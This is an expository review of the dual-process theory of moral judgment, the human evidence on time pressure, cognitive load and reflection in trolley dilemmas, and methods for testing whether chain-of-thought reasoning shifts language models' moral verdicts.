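# Deliberation and dual-process effects in the moral judgments of language models

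## What is the dual-process theory of moral judgment, and why test language models for it?

The dual-process theory of moral judgment holds that people decide whether an act is right or wrong through two kinds of mental process: fast intuition, which inclines them against causing harm, and slower reflection, in which they weigh outcomes. The two can lead to different answers, and then they compete. The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues have developed the theory since 2001, mostly by asking people about imaginary cases in which killing one person would save several.

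Researchers now put the same cases to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model can answer immediately or write out some reasoning first. These two ways of answering somewhat resemble a person's gut reaction and considered view, but it is still unclear how close the resemblance is.

### Two cases and the usual answers

Most of this research uses sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which harming one person would save several others. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge over the track, next to a large stranger, and can save the five only by pushing the stranger off. The fall will kill the stranger, whose body will stop the trolley. Both cases trade one life for five, but people judge them differently.

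*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest set of figures, from 70,000 people who answered the cases on a public website. Averaged over countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. In the loop case, the side track bends back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the side track. The order was the same in all 42 countries, although the percentages varied a good deal, especially for the footbridge.

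These respondents were volunteers, and of the roughly 20,000 who completed a background survey, three quarters were men and three quarters were under 32. The 51% is also high compared with older reports, in which most people refused to push. Awad and colleagues suggest that growing acceptance among younger generations and the make-up of their own sample may explain this. No single human figure for the footbridge case can therefore serve as the standard for a model's answer, but the gap between the two cases is a much more reliable standard.

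Researchers call the answer that endorses the sacrifice the utilitarian verdict and the answer that rejects it the deontological verdict. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, give the usual explanation that deontological perspectives emphasise rules, rights and duties, while utilitarian judgments follow the greater good. The terms describe answers, not the reasoning behind them, whether the answer comes from a person or a language model. Someone who would push the stranger may never have heard of utilitarianism, or may mind killing less than most people do. A model can also decline to choose. Refusals belong in neither category, because they can reflect caution rather than a judgment that the sacrifice is wrong.

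Both cases are conflict dilemmas, because following the rule against harming means saving fewer lives. Stories in which someone kills without saving anyone contain no such conflict, so they are useful as controls.

### Greene's theory

One philosophical proposal for why people accept one killing more readily than the other was that pushing the stranger uses a human being as a means, whereas the person on the side track just happens to be in the way. The loop case is a problem for this proposal, since there too a person's body stops the trolley and most people still approve. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene and colleagues (2001) proposed a psychological explanation, that the thought of pushing someone to their death causes a stronger emotional response than the thought of hitting a switch, and that this response accounts for the different answers.

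To test the idea, they ran two brain-scanning experiments, each with nine people and 60 dilemmas. Some dilemmas were "personal", like the footbridge, some were "impersonal", like the switch, and some had no moral content, such as whether to take a bus or a train. During the personal dilemmas, brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion were more active, and areas linked to working memory were mostly less active. These scans are weak support on their own because the samples were tiny and neuroscientists have since interpreted several of the "emotional" areas as part of a network for imagining scenes that aren't present. A follow-up study, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), added the other half of the theory when it found that difficult personal dilemmas also engaged regions associated with abstract reasoning and cognitive control.

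In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene (2009) summarises the theory as the claim that automatic emotional responses drive characteristically deontological judgments, while controlled cognitive processes drive characteristically utilitarian ones. In the footbridge case, something about the act provokes a strong negative response, which conflicts with controlled thinking that favours saving the five. The aversion usually prevails. In the switch case, the aversion is weaker and the weighing of outcomes tends to prevail. A person who decides to push has to override the aversion, which the 2001 paper likened to naming the ink colour when the word "red" appears in green. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene (2013) compares the two processes to a camera's automatic settings, which are efficient but inflexible, and its manual mode, which is flexible but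 inefficient.

One trigger of the aversion that has held up is personal force, the use of one's own muscles against the victim. Bago and colleagues found that it affected verdicts in every cultural cluster they studied. Greene points out that the dual-process theory could be right even if his first guess about the trigger was wrong, or the reverse. A single system could in principle produce the same answers by weighing features of the act against the number of lives. So if a language model accepts the switch and rejects the push, its answers match the human pattern, but the match is not evidence of two processes inside it.

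Psychologists therefore look for dual-process signatures, patterns of results that the theory specifically predicts. For example, making people hurry or hold a string of digits in memory would change their verdicts in conflict dilemmas but not in other dilemmas.

Some of the most striking evidence comes from patients with brain damage. In a study cited in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (Greene, 2023), patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that helps bring emotion into decisions, gave about five times as many utilitarian verdicts as comparison subjects. Patients with damage to the hippocampus tend to give fewer. Greene still defends two distinct processes because of such cases, but he drops the claim that one starts before the other, since too many studies had found that utilitarian answers take no longer. In his revised theory, both responses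 come to mind quickly, and further processing decides between them. One response is a feeling that the act is wrong. The other rests on an explicit understanding of costs and benefits, which may take very little deliberation when the choice is between five lives and one.

Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, raises the more basic objection that the evidence does not tie automatic processing to deontological verdicts and controlled processing to utilitarian ones. If he is right, there is no general reason to expect reflection to make verdicts more utilitarian.

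In Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, a quick intuition delivers the moral verdict, and reasoning follows when someone needs to justify it. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) set out this model in the same year as Greene's first scans. It describes the reasoner as more like a lawyer building a case than a judge looking for the truth. Haidt cites cases of moral dumbfounding, in which people hold to a verdict while admitting that they can give no reason for it. He accepts that people sometimes reason their way to a new view in private, but expects this to be rare and to happen mainly when the first intuition is weak. He thinks reasoning has more influence when one person's argument triggers new intuitions in another. Greene and Haidt agree that intuition is powerful but differ over how often private reflection changes the verdict.

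### What a language model does when it answers

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until the reply is complete. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as memory-less functions, because each new conversation starts from nothing unless something outside the model supplies earlier text.

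Suppose a model reads the footbridge case, with an instruction to reply yes or no, and assigns a probability of 0.3 to "yes" and 0.7 to "no". Over a hundred fresh conversations, it will reject the push about seventy times. If the experimenter sets the software to always pick the most likely token, the model will reject the push every time, and the results won't show the 0.3 probability of "yes". Careful studies therefore repeat each question many times or, where the developer allows it, read the probabilities directly.

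Developers first train a language model to predict a vast body of text, which includes a great deal of writing about trolley problems. They then use example replies, and ratings of replies, to turn the model into an assistant and shape its tone and caution, including which questions it declines. Its verdict on the footbridge case may therefore reflect both what people have written about the case and what the developers rewarded. It helps to record separately what a model decides, what reasons it writes and whether it answers at all, because training can change any one of these without changing the others.

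A direct answer is a verdict with no written reasoning before it. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. At first, people got models to produce one by asking, for instance by telling them to think step by step. Later, reasoning-trained models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 learned to produce one by default, mostly through reinforcement learning. In this training, the model makes many attempts at a problem, often one in mathematics or programming with a checkable answer, and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Moral dilemmas don't have checkable answers, so it is hard to predict how this training will affect a model's verdicts on them.

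Many recent models also have a thinking mode, a setting that turns on the chain of thought or lengthens it. This lets experimenters vary the amount of reasoning within a single model, which is useful because two different models differ in many ways besides how much they reason.

The mechanics are simple enough to write down. Each new token takes one further pass through the network, so a direct answer of one word gets a single pass once the model has read the question. A chain of 1,000 tokens adds 1,000 passes, and each can draw on everything already written. Let *q* be the question, *a* the verdict and *c* a chain of thought. A direct answer is a draw from P(*a* | *q*), the probability of the verdict given the question. With a chain of thought, the probability of the verdict becomes

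Σ P(*c* | *q*) × P(*a* | *q*, *c*),

where the sum runs over all the chains that the model might write. The second factor is where written reasoning can make a difference. If it stays much the same whatever the chain contains, the reasoning is decoration.

### Why researchers compare the two

A model's direct answer resembles an intuition because it comes without visible steps, while a chain of thought resembles reflection because it takes more time and computation and proceeds by steps a reader can follow. Haidt distinguishes the two in people in nearly the same way. He says intuition produces an outcome without awareness of how it came about, while reasoning has steps, at least some of them conscious. Models also allow a cleaner experiment. Psychologists can hurry or distract people but cannot stop them from reasoning entirely, whereas researchers can ask a model the same question with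 or without written reasoning.

The training text gives a further reason to expect something like the human pattern. Saim and Jiang (2026) argue in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* that people wrote this text under the influence of the quick, emotional judgments that Haidt and Greene describe. A model could learn to associate certain acts with condemnation without feeling anything, and its direct answers might then lean in the same direction as human aversion.

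So far, though, this is only an analogy, and it is weak in places. Haidt's table of the two systems lists reasoning as "platform independent", meaning that any rule-following organism or machine could carry it out, and intuition as dependent on the brain and body that house it. By that table, a language model might have the reasoning system but lack the intuitive one. The lesion studies separate two systems in the human brain, but in a language model the same network writes both the chain of thought and the verdict. Worse, a short reply differs from a long one mainly in speed, which is the part of the theory that Greene gave up in 2023. A model that answers "push" at once may still have compared five lives with one in a single pass.

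An analogy can still be useful if it predicts results. Greene's theory suggests that reasoning first will shift a language model's verdicts on conflict dilemmas towards the greater number, while Kahane's doubts would allow the shift to vary from case to case. Haidt's account suggests that the verdicts will change little but be better argued. If two considerations really compete inside a model, there should be some trace of the conflict, perhaps longer reasoning or less stable answers where the rule and the count of lives disagree. When a model writes reasons before its verdict, researchers can also test how far those reasons reflect what produced the answer, a property called faithfulness, and whether the answer would have been the same without them.

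## How firm are the human effects of time pressure, cognitive load and reflection?

Psychologists have tested well over ten thousand people to see whether time pressure or distraction makes utilitarian judgments less common and reflection makes them more common. The effect, if it exists, is small. Any comparison with language models has to account for this, because a model cannot reproduce an effect that people do not reliably show.

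*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) sorts the experiments by method. Under cognitive load, people judge a dilemma while doing a second task, such as remembering a pattern of dots. Under time restriction, they must answer before a deadline or wait before answering. Induction means telling people to think carefully or to trust their first impression, or giving them puzzles that put them in a reflective frame of mind. Ego depletion means tiring people out beforehand. One experiment did this by keeping 26 people awake for 53 hours.

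### The early experiments

Greene and colleagues (2008) ran the best-known load experiment. Eighty-two students judged dilemmas like the footbridge, either undisturbed or while watching a stream of digits and responding to every 5. The researchers expected load to make utilitarian verdicts both rarer and slower, according to Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*. People under load took longer to reach utilitarian verdicts but reached about as many of them. The paper's title, *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, is therefore easy to misread as a claim that load made these verdicts rarer.

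The delay fits the idea that these people first had to override an aversion. But Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue that the theory predicts only the direction of such effects, not their size, and that a researcher who finds no effect can always say the dilemma didn't arouse enough emotion. They also object to inferring how people reasoned from the verdicts they reached. If half the participants endorse a sacrifice and half reject it, the split could come from two kinds of reasoning, from one kind that often goes wrong, or from random answers.

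Other early experiments did find a change in the verdicts themselves. Conway and Gawronski (2013) had 56 students judge dilemmas, and those who had to hold a string of characters in memory while judging gave fewer utilitarian verdicts. Suter and Hertwig (2011) had 67 students answer either against a deadline or after an enforced delay. In a second experiment, they told 80 students either to answer quickly and intuitively or to take their time. They reported that people who answered fast gave fewer utilitarian verdicts.

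Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) encouraged reflection instead of hindering it. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. They expected that people who had just noticed themselves making such a mistake would also distrust their first reaction to a dilemma. In samples of 92 and 72 people, those who did the puzzles first gave more utilitarian verdicts than those who had not yet seen them.

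### Larger samples

All of these experiments had fewer than a hundred participants. A sample that small can easily produce an effect by chance, and if journals prefer positive results, those chance effects are the ones readers see.

In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög and colleagues (2016) assigned 543 people to answer moral dilemmas under time pressure and 559 to answer after a delay. The hurried group gave utilitarian verdicts in 48.6% of the dilemmas and the delayed group in 45.3%. This small difference was in the opposite direction to the one dual-process theory predicts, and it was not statistically significant. In a separate experiment, 143 people judged under cognitive load and 168 without it. The group under load was slightly less utilitarian, as the theory predicts, but this difference was not significant either.

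The puzzle effect has not held up well either. Florian Cova and colleagues repeated the experiment in a project that re-ran well-known studies in experimental philosophy. They tested 298 participants, about three times as many as in the larger of Paxton's two samples, and did not find the shift towards utilitarian verdicts.

Some negative results went largely unnoticed for years. In *Short-Term Retention, Time Pressure, and Accessibility Tasks Do Not Interfere*, Houston (2010) reports four online experiments with a total of 686 people. The experiments used three tasks that should have made utilitarian verdicts harder to reach, but none of them did. The paper was a master's thesis at Harvard, Greene's university, and never appeared in a journal.

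There is also evidence that reflection can favour the rule against harming. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports an experiment in which thinking about the reasons for a choice made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. McPhetres and colleagues (2018) concluded from three experiments (with 220, 186 and 801 participants) that reflection contributes to the deontological verdicts of religious people. These results are consistent with Kahane's objection to Greene that nothing ties slow thinking to one type of verdict. Someone taught that killing is always wrong may need time to apply that rule, just as someone else needs time to count the lives.

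### Asking for two answers

Comparing a hurried group with an unhurried one can hide changes of mind that cancel out. If 50% of each group endorses the sacrifice, the experimenter cannot tell whether reflection changed nobody's mind or changed equal numbers of minds in each direction. The two-response method avoids this problem by asking the same person twice.

The participant first memorises a pattern of dots, then judges the dilemma before a deadline while still remembering the pattern. This first answer is meant to be as close to pure intuition as an experiment can get. The participant then sees the same dilemma again, with no dots to remember and no deadline, and gives a final answer after thinking for as long as they like.

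Write D for a deontological verdict and U for a utilitarian one. Each pair of answers is then DD, UU, DU or UD, where DU means that the person rejected the sacrifice at first and endorsed it on reflection. The informative figure is the share of final utilitarian verdicts that were utilitarian from the start:

UU / (UU + DU).

Greene's original account predicts that most people who reach a utilitarian verdict take the DU path, starting with a deontological response and changing it after deliberation. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Intuitive Greater Good*, found that the great majority of people who ended with a utilitarian verdict had already given it under time pressure and cognitive load. A minority changed their minds as Greene's account describes.

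The two-response results count against the older view that a utilitarian verdict is a slow correction, but Greene's revised theory already allows for quick utilitarian answers. People may repeat their first answer to stay consistent, which would hide some changes of mind but would not explain why so many hurried first answers were utilitarian. A better objection is that any deadline long enough for reading the question also leaves some time to think about it.

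### How psychologists detect conflict

A person who refuses to push the stranger may have been inclined to save the five and decided against it, or may never have considered them. The verdict is the same either way, so Michał Białek and Wim De Neys compare each conflict dilemma with a reversed version in which the sacrifice would kill five people to save one. There, both the rule against harming and the number of lives favor doing nothing. If people who refuse are ignoring the number of lives, reversing it should make no difference to them.

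Białek and De Neys (2016) found that people who gave deontological verdicts were slower and less confident on conflict dilemmas than on the reversed ones. Other researchers have tracked people's mouse movements as they choose between two answers in opposite corners of the screen. The mouse's path bends more in conflict dilemmas, as if people were also drawn to the answer they reject, and it bends equally whichever answer they choose.

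These results left open whether noticing the conflict takes deliberation. Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, addressed this by adding cognitive load. In their first experiment, 261 people recruited online each judged four dilemmas, two in the conflict version and two reversed. Before the decisive part of each story, half of the participants saw a hard-to-remember pattern of five dots scattered over a four-by-four grid, and the other half saw an easy pattern of four dots in a straight line. After each verdict, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and then picked out the pattern they had memorised. Białek and De Neys excluded anyone who did badly on the dot task, since those people might not have been under load, which left 191 participants.

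On conflict dilemmas, people who gave deontological verdicts were 0.66 points less confident than on the reversed versions, a drop of about 12%. The drop was no smaller under the heavy load of the difficult dot pattern. If noticing the five lives had required slow, effortful thought, this load should have prevented some people from noticing them. Białek and De Neys conclude that people are intuitively drawn to saving the greater number. A second experiment with slightly different wording found nearly the same drop, 0.64 points, and the result held in a third.

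The reversed versions also address the worry that distracted people answer at random. Across the first experiment, participants endorsed the sacrifice 80% of the time in conflict dilemmas and 11.6% in reversed ones, which they could not have done without understanding the stories.

These experiments have several limitations. Fewer than 50 people gave deontological verdicts in the first experiment, because most participants endorsed the sacrifice. Utilitarian responders also lost confidence, by 0.33 points, but this drop is harder to interpret because it compares confidence in a "yes" in one version with confidence in a "no" in the other, and people may be less sure when they say yes to killing. The slower answers found in 2016 did not reappear in the first experiment of 2017, possibly because the timer now ran while people were still reading. Lower confidence is therefore a more dependable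 sign of conflict than longer answering time.

The wording of the question also mattered. The first experiment asked "Would you do it?", and heavy load made utilitarian answers less common. The second asked whether the act was morally acceptable, and load had no significant effect, with a slight trend toward more utilitarian answers. Changing the question also lowered the overall share of utilitarian answers from 80% to 66%. That difference is larger than most of the effects of load or time pressure in this literature, so researchers who compare two groups, or a person with a machine, need to use the same wording for both.

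The conflict people feel over a moral dilemma may come from a single process weighing competing considerations, rather than from a clash between a slow process and a fast one. In *Decision conflict drives reaction times and utilitarian responses in sacrificial dilemmas*, Rosas and colleagues presented dilemmas in which the case for the sacrifice ranged from weak to very strong, and asked people how conflicted they felt. People felt least conflicted at the two ends of the range. A single process would also produce this pattern, since a decision is hardest when the two sides are nearly balanced.

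### People who tend to reflect

Other studies measure how people usually think, without manipulating it, and test whether this predicts their verdicts. *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Simpson, 2024) describes the evidence linking reflection with utilitarian verdicts as considerable, at least when the person sacrificed is someone else. People tend to give more utilitarian verdicts if they do well on puzzles like the bat and ball, enjoy reasoning, or have a larger working memory.

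Utilitarian judgment seems to be linked more to a habit of thinking than to intelligence. Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) gave intelligence tests to 675 people across three studies and found practically no correlation (−0.02) between their scores and utilitarian verdicts.

Correlations of this kind are more consistent than the experimental results, but they are weaker evidence about cause. A person who likes puzzles may also differ from others in upbringing, religion or sensitivity to other people's suffering. That sensitivity matters a good deal here. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* (2014), a paper about people who have trouble identifying their own emotions, argues that a utilitarian verdict can come from either more deliberation or weaker concern for the victim. A questionnaire about thinking style measures only the tendency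 to deliberate.

### How large the effects are

Two recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, quantify the experimental evidence. Rehren combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. He expressed each result as *g*, the difference between two groups divided by the spread of answers within them. A positive *g* means the effect was in the direction the theory predicted. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect. The table gives his main estimates.

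| Studies included | Pooled *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 68 studies | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| Only high-conflict personal dilemmas, like the footbridge | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Studies that confirmed their manipulation had worked | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| Student samples | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| Several methods at once, such as a deadline plus instructions | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.00 |
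| Peer-reviewed studies | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Studies without peer review, such as theses | −0.05 | −0.24 to 0.14 |

The overall effect narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Two other results are more damaging to the theory. High-conflict personal dilemmas, which Greene recommended as the proper test, show no clear effect. Experiments that combine several methods should produce the strongest effect, but their effect is in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

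Rehren also found signs that small studies with unfavorable results had gone unpublished. One standard correction for this lowers the estimate to −0.02, and another lowers it to −0.11 but is known to over-correct. He concludes that the experiments do not support Greene's theory. However, the studies that checked whether their manipulation had worked do show a small effect in the predicted direction, and many of the others may have used manipulations too weak to hurry or distract participants much.

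Fahrenwaldt, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive deontology?*, drew on a broader set of studies and reached a more favourable conclusion. They pooled 731 effects from 139 published and unpublished studies and found a small but statistically significant tendency for intuition to favour deontological verdicts (odds ratio 1.18, 95% interval 1.10 to 1.26). If 50% of people who take their time give a utilitarian verdict, about 46% of people relying on intuition would do so.

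The two results look opposed, but they are close once they are on the same scale. An odds ratio converts approximately to a standardised difference through

*g* ≈ ln(OR) × √3/π,

which turns 1.18 into about 0.09, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.13. Rehren's interval runs from 0.00 to 0.12. The disagreement is over whether the effect differs from zero, and nobody who has pooled the data thinks that it is large. It also varies a lot. Rehren traces about 81% of the variation in his data to differences between effects within the same study, so the choice of dilemma or measure may matter more than who ran the experiment.

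An effect this small explains much of the confusion in the literature. An experimenter who asks each person one question needs roughly 2,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to about 46%. Asking several questions reduces that number somewhat, but Suter and Hertwig had 67 people in total, and even Tinghög and colleagues had fewer than 600 per group. Some of the early positive findings were probably due to luck, and some of the failures to replicate them could have missed a real effect.

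Whether hurry, load or reflection changes people's verdicts is therefore still in dispute, and the pooled evidence allows a shift of a few percentage points at most. The finding that people feel the conflict even when they give deontological verdicts is better supported, since it has appeared in several experiments and with different measures, although De Neys and his collaborators did much of the work. The finding that most people who endorse a sacrifice on reflection would have endorsed it at once is also better supported. Reflective people tend to be more utilitarian, but nobody has shown that their reflection is the reason.

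If a language model responded to hurry as people do, then, its verdicts would shift a few points towards deontological ones, or not at all. If reasoning first changes a model's verdicts by thirty points, reasoning clearly affects its answers, but the effect is far larger than any psychologists have reliably produced in people.

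## What can stand in for speed, load and reflection in a language model?

Psychologists can get people to reflect less by setting a deadline or giving them digits to remember. Neither method transfers neatly to a language model, which doesn't feel time passing and can look back at the digits. An experimenter can instead change the prompt, the text between the prompt and the verdict, or the model itself, but it is easy to change more than one of these by accident.

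### What a chain of thought adds to the computation

A language model computes each token by passing the text through a fixed stack of layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that information can travel at most as many steps in one pass as there are layers. Writing "answer quickly" or "think carefully" in the prompt doesn't change the number of layers. If anything, telling the model to hurry slightly increases the computation, because the instruction lengthens the prompt. So if the two instructions lead to different verdicts when the reply is a single token, such as "yes" or "A", the cause is the meaning of the words, not a shortage of time.

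A chain of thought changes the computation by adding passes that can build on one another. This matters a great deal in arithmetic. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which a fairly small model solved 20.6% of a set of school maths problems when it wrote out the steps and 5.2% when it was trained to skip them. Comparing five deaths with one takes much less calculation, so if a chain changes a model's verdict on the footbridge case, the more likely reason is that it brings in considerations that had little weight in the direct answer.

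The earlier formula for a verdict after reasoning, Σ P(*c* | *q*) × P(*a* | *q*, *c*), also depends on its first factor, the probability that the model writes a given chain. Suppose a model endorses the push in 30% of direct answers. When it reasons first, 70% of its chains focus on the five people, and it endorses the push after 80% of those. The other 30% focus on using a stranger as a tool, and it endorses the push after 10% of those. The overall rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, or 59%. If a slightly different prompt makes half the chains focus on the stranger, the rate falls to 45%, although the model responds to each kind of chain as before. Reasoning can therefore raise or lower the rate depending on what the model reasons about, which the wording of the prompt influences.

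### Ways of getting more or less reasoning

One simple comparison varies the order of the reply. The model either reasons before giving its verdict or gives the verdict first and then explains it. The two replies can be equally long and contain the same kinds of sentence, but in the answer-first version the reasons are post hoc and come too late to affect the verdict. A prompt that asks for an explanation might still make that verdict more cautious, but this comparison holds more constant than most.

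Asking a model to think step by step lengthens its chain of thought and also changes the prompt. The phrase is common in maths exercises, so adding it to a trolley case may make a model more inclined to treat the case as a calculation. Leaving it out doesn't guarantee a direct answer, because chat models often write a paragraph of considerations without being asked. Experimenters who want direct answers have to ask for them explicitly, for example by requesting a single letter, as Reblitz-Richardson did in *Principled Under Pressure* (2026).

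Thinking mode avoids the problem of comparing two different models, but companies define the setting differently. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five models with thinking on and with it off, or as close to off as each company allowed. For Gemini 3 Flash the lowest setting was "minimal", which still runs a little reasoning, so the comparison was between very little reasoning and slightly more. For GPT-5.5 it was between "none" and "medium". The prompt asked for the verdict first, then a few sentences of reasoning. With thinking off, those sentences could not have influenced the verdict, and with thinking on, the model had already reasoned before it began the visible reply.

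Varying the level of reasoning effort allows a finer test. If reasoning causes a shift, more of it might cause a larger one, at least up to a point. However, an effort level only influences how much the model writes, and a token budget only caps it. In Madur's data, average reasoning length ran from 33 tokens in one model to 2,639 in another, so researchers need to report the lengths they got. They also can't just compare long chains with short ones afterwards, because a model may write more about difficult cases, and those may get different verdicts anyway.

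A reasoning-trained model and its ordinary counterpart have different weights. They may have learned from different examples and been trained to refuse different things, so a difference in their verdicts needn't come from the reasoning. Models can differ considerably even without any reasoning training. Reblitz-Richardson studied two models that different developers had built on the same Llama-3.1 weights, and only one showed a measurable tendency to give in to pressure and choose options it had judged to be wrong. A better design compares the reasoning-trained model's verdicts with and without its chain of thought, if the software allows that.

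A prompt that describes a deadline, such as "you have three seconds to decide", changes only the question the model is asked. The training text contains many accounts of hurried people, and a model may produce the verdict such a person would be likely to give. That would be evidence of what the model has learned about people in a hurry, but it would not show that the model was short of time. The exception is a model that is free to write a chain of thought and writes a shorter one when told to hurry. The amount of reasoning has then changed, and the experimenter can check this by counting tokens.

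Cognitive load is harder to imitate. In the human experiments, a person has to keep rehearsing digits to remember them, and the rehearsal competes with thinking about the dilemma. Digits in a model's prompt stay available without rehearsal, so they don't use up memory that the dilemma also needs, though they may distract the model in some other way. Stopping the chain of thought early, or making the model repeatedly interrupt it to write out the digits, would come closer to the human experiments.

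### Why length needs its own control

A chain of thought about a dilemma supplies moral considerations, but it also adds computation and puts perhaps several hundred words between the question and the answer. Either of these might change the answer, regardless of what the words are about.

Extra tokens can sometimes improve a language model's answers even when they contain no reasoning. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) compares immediate answers with answers given after a chain of thought or after meaningless filler, such as a row of dots. Models specially trained to use the dots solved some artificial problems as well as they did with written reasoning, but Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on ordinary test questions. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) tested filler on several open models without any special training. Accuracy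 rose by up to 12.4 percentage points in the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and by less in larger ones. With more than about a thousand filler tokens, accuracy on multiple-choice questions usually fell to roughly the level of guessing.

These questions had correct answers, so the results don't show how filler affects moral verdicts. They show only that extra length can change which option a model picks. A row of dots is also an incomplete control, because the experimenter supplies it. The model can do more computation while processing the dots, but it can't write down an intermediate result and build on it, as it can in its own chain of thought.

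The best control is therefore text of about the same length that the model writes itself, about something other than what it ought to do. Reblitz-Richardson used a detailed restatement of the situation without any evaluation. This is not fully neutral, because a restatement repeats how many people are in danger and what would happen to the victim. Reasoning about an unrelated topic avoids that problem but leads the model away from the case. An experiment with both controls would be more convincing than one with either alone.

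Length can also get mixed up with style. Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, trained models to prefer either intuitive or analytical answers to 2,000 everyday questions. The analytical answers were originally much longer, so a model could have learned merely to write more. The researchers therefore rewrote the answers until the two kinds averaged 82 and 84 tokens. The "intuitive" models learned to sound more definite and to rely on rules of thumb, but they do not necessarily compute less than the analytical ones before reaching an answer.

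### When non-answers disappear

Suppose a model responds to the footbridge case a hundred times directly and a hundred times after reasoning, with these invented results:

| | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian verdicts | 30 | 48 |
| Deontological verdicts | 30 | 48 |
| Non-answers | 40 | 4 |
| Utilitarian share of all replies | 30% | 48% |
| Utilitarian share of clear answers | 50% | 50% |

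Utilitarian and deontological verdicts each rose by 18 points as a share of all replies, so the model has become more willing to answer without leaning further towards either side. A researcher who counts only the utilitarian verdicts could mistake their rise for a shift towards utilitarianism. GPT-4o's refusals create this problem in real comparisons.

The share among clear answers can mislead too, because the model may have declined mostly when it would otherwise have rejected the push. The true utilitarian rate for direct answers was 30% if all 40 non-answers would have been deontological, and 70% if they would all have been utilitarian. After reasoning, the range is only 48% to 52%. The data are therefore compatible with a shift of up to 22 points in either direction, so a study should report the counts of utilitarian verdicts, deontological verdicts and non-answers.

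Pressing a model to choose reduces the number of non-answers, but it also lengthens the prompt, which now includes the model's refusal and the demand for a choice. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), several models at first declined to endorse an action, and the researchers pressed them to choose. The longer prompt is acceptable if every condition gets the same treatment. If only the direct answers need pressing, the conditions no longer differ only in the amount of reasoning.

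### Process dissociation

Even a clean shift in verdicts may occur either because the model gives more weight to the number of lives or because it gives less weight to the harm. Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, adapted process dissociation to separate these possibilities in people.

The technique needs two versions of each story. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) describes a car accident story in which a young mother carrying a child falls in front of your car, and you can avoid them only by swerving into an old lady. Conway and Gawronski call this kind of conflict dilemma "incongruent". In the "congruent" version, swerving would hit a group of children, so both the rule against harming and the number of lives favour staying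 on course.

The method assumes that a person follows the outcomes with probability *U*. If not, they follow the rule against harming with probability *D*. If neither determines the answer, they accept the harm. This gives

P(reject | congruent) = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

P(reject | incongruent) = (1 − *U*) × *D*.

Subtracting the second equation from the first, and then rearranging the second, yields

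*U* = P(reject | congruent) − P(reject | incongruent)

*D* = P(reject | incongruent) / (1 − *U*).

Suppose a model that answers directly rejects the harm in 90% of congruent cases and 40% of incongruent ones. Its *U* is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and its *D* is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. After reasoning, it rejects the harm in 24% of incongruent cases. The next table shows two ways this could have happened.

| | Rejects, congruent | Rejects, incongruent | *U* | *D* |
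|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 90% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| After reasoning, more weight on outcomes | 94% | 24% | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| After reasoning, less resistance to harm | 74% | 24% | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The last two rows look the same on conflict dilemmas but differ on congruent ones. In the last row, the model has also become more willing to accept harm that has no net benefit, which utilitarian reflection would not support.

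In Conway and Gawronski's experiments, cognitive load lowered people's *U* and left *D* unchanged, while encouraging empathy raised *D* and left *U* unchanged. Ludwig and colleagues report that a later analysis of 40 studies found only a weak correlation between *U* and *D*, about 0.10. In their own experiments, harming someone as a means raised *D* and lowered *U*, and so did harming someone directly. Researchers could not have separated these effects using the percentage of accepted sacrifices.

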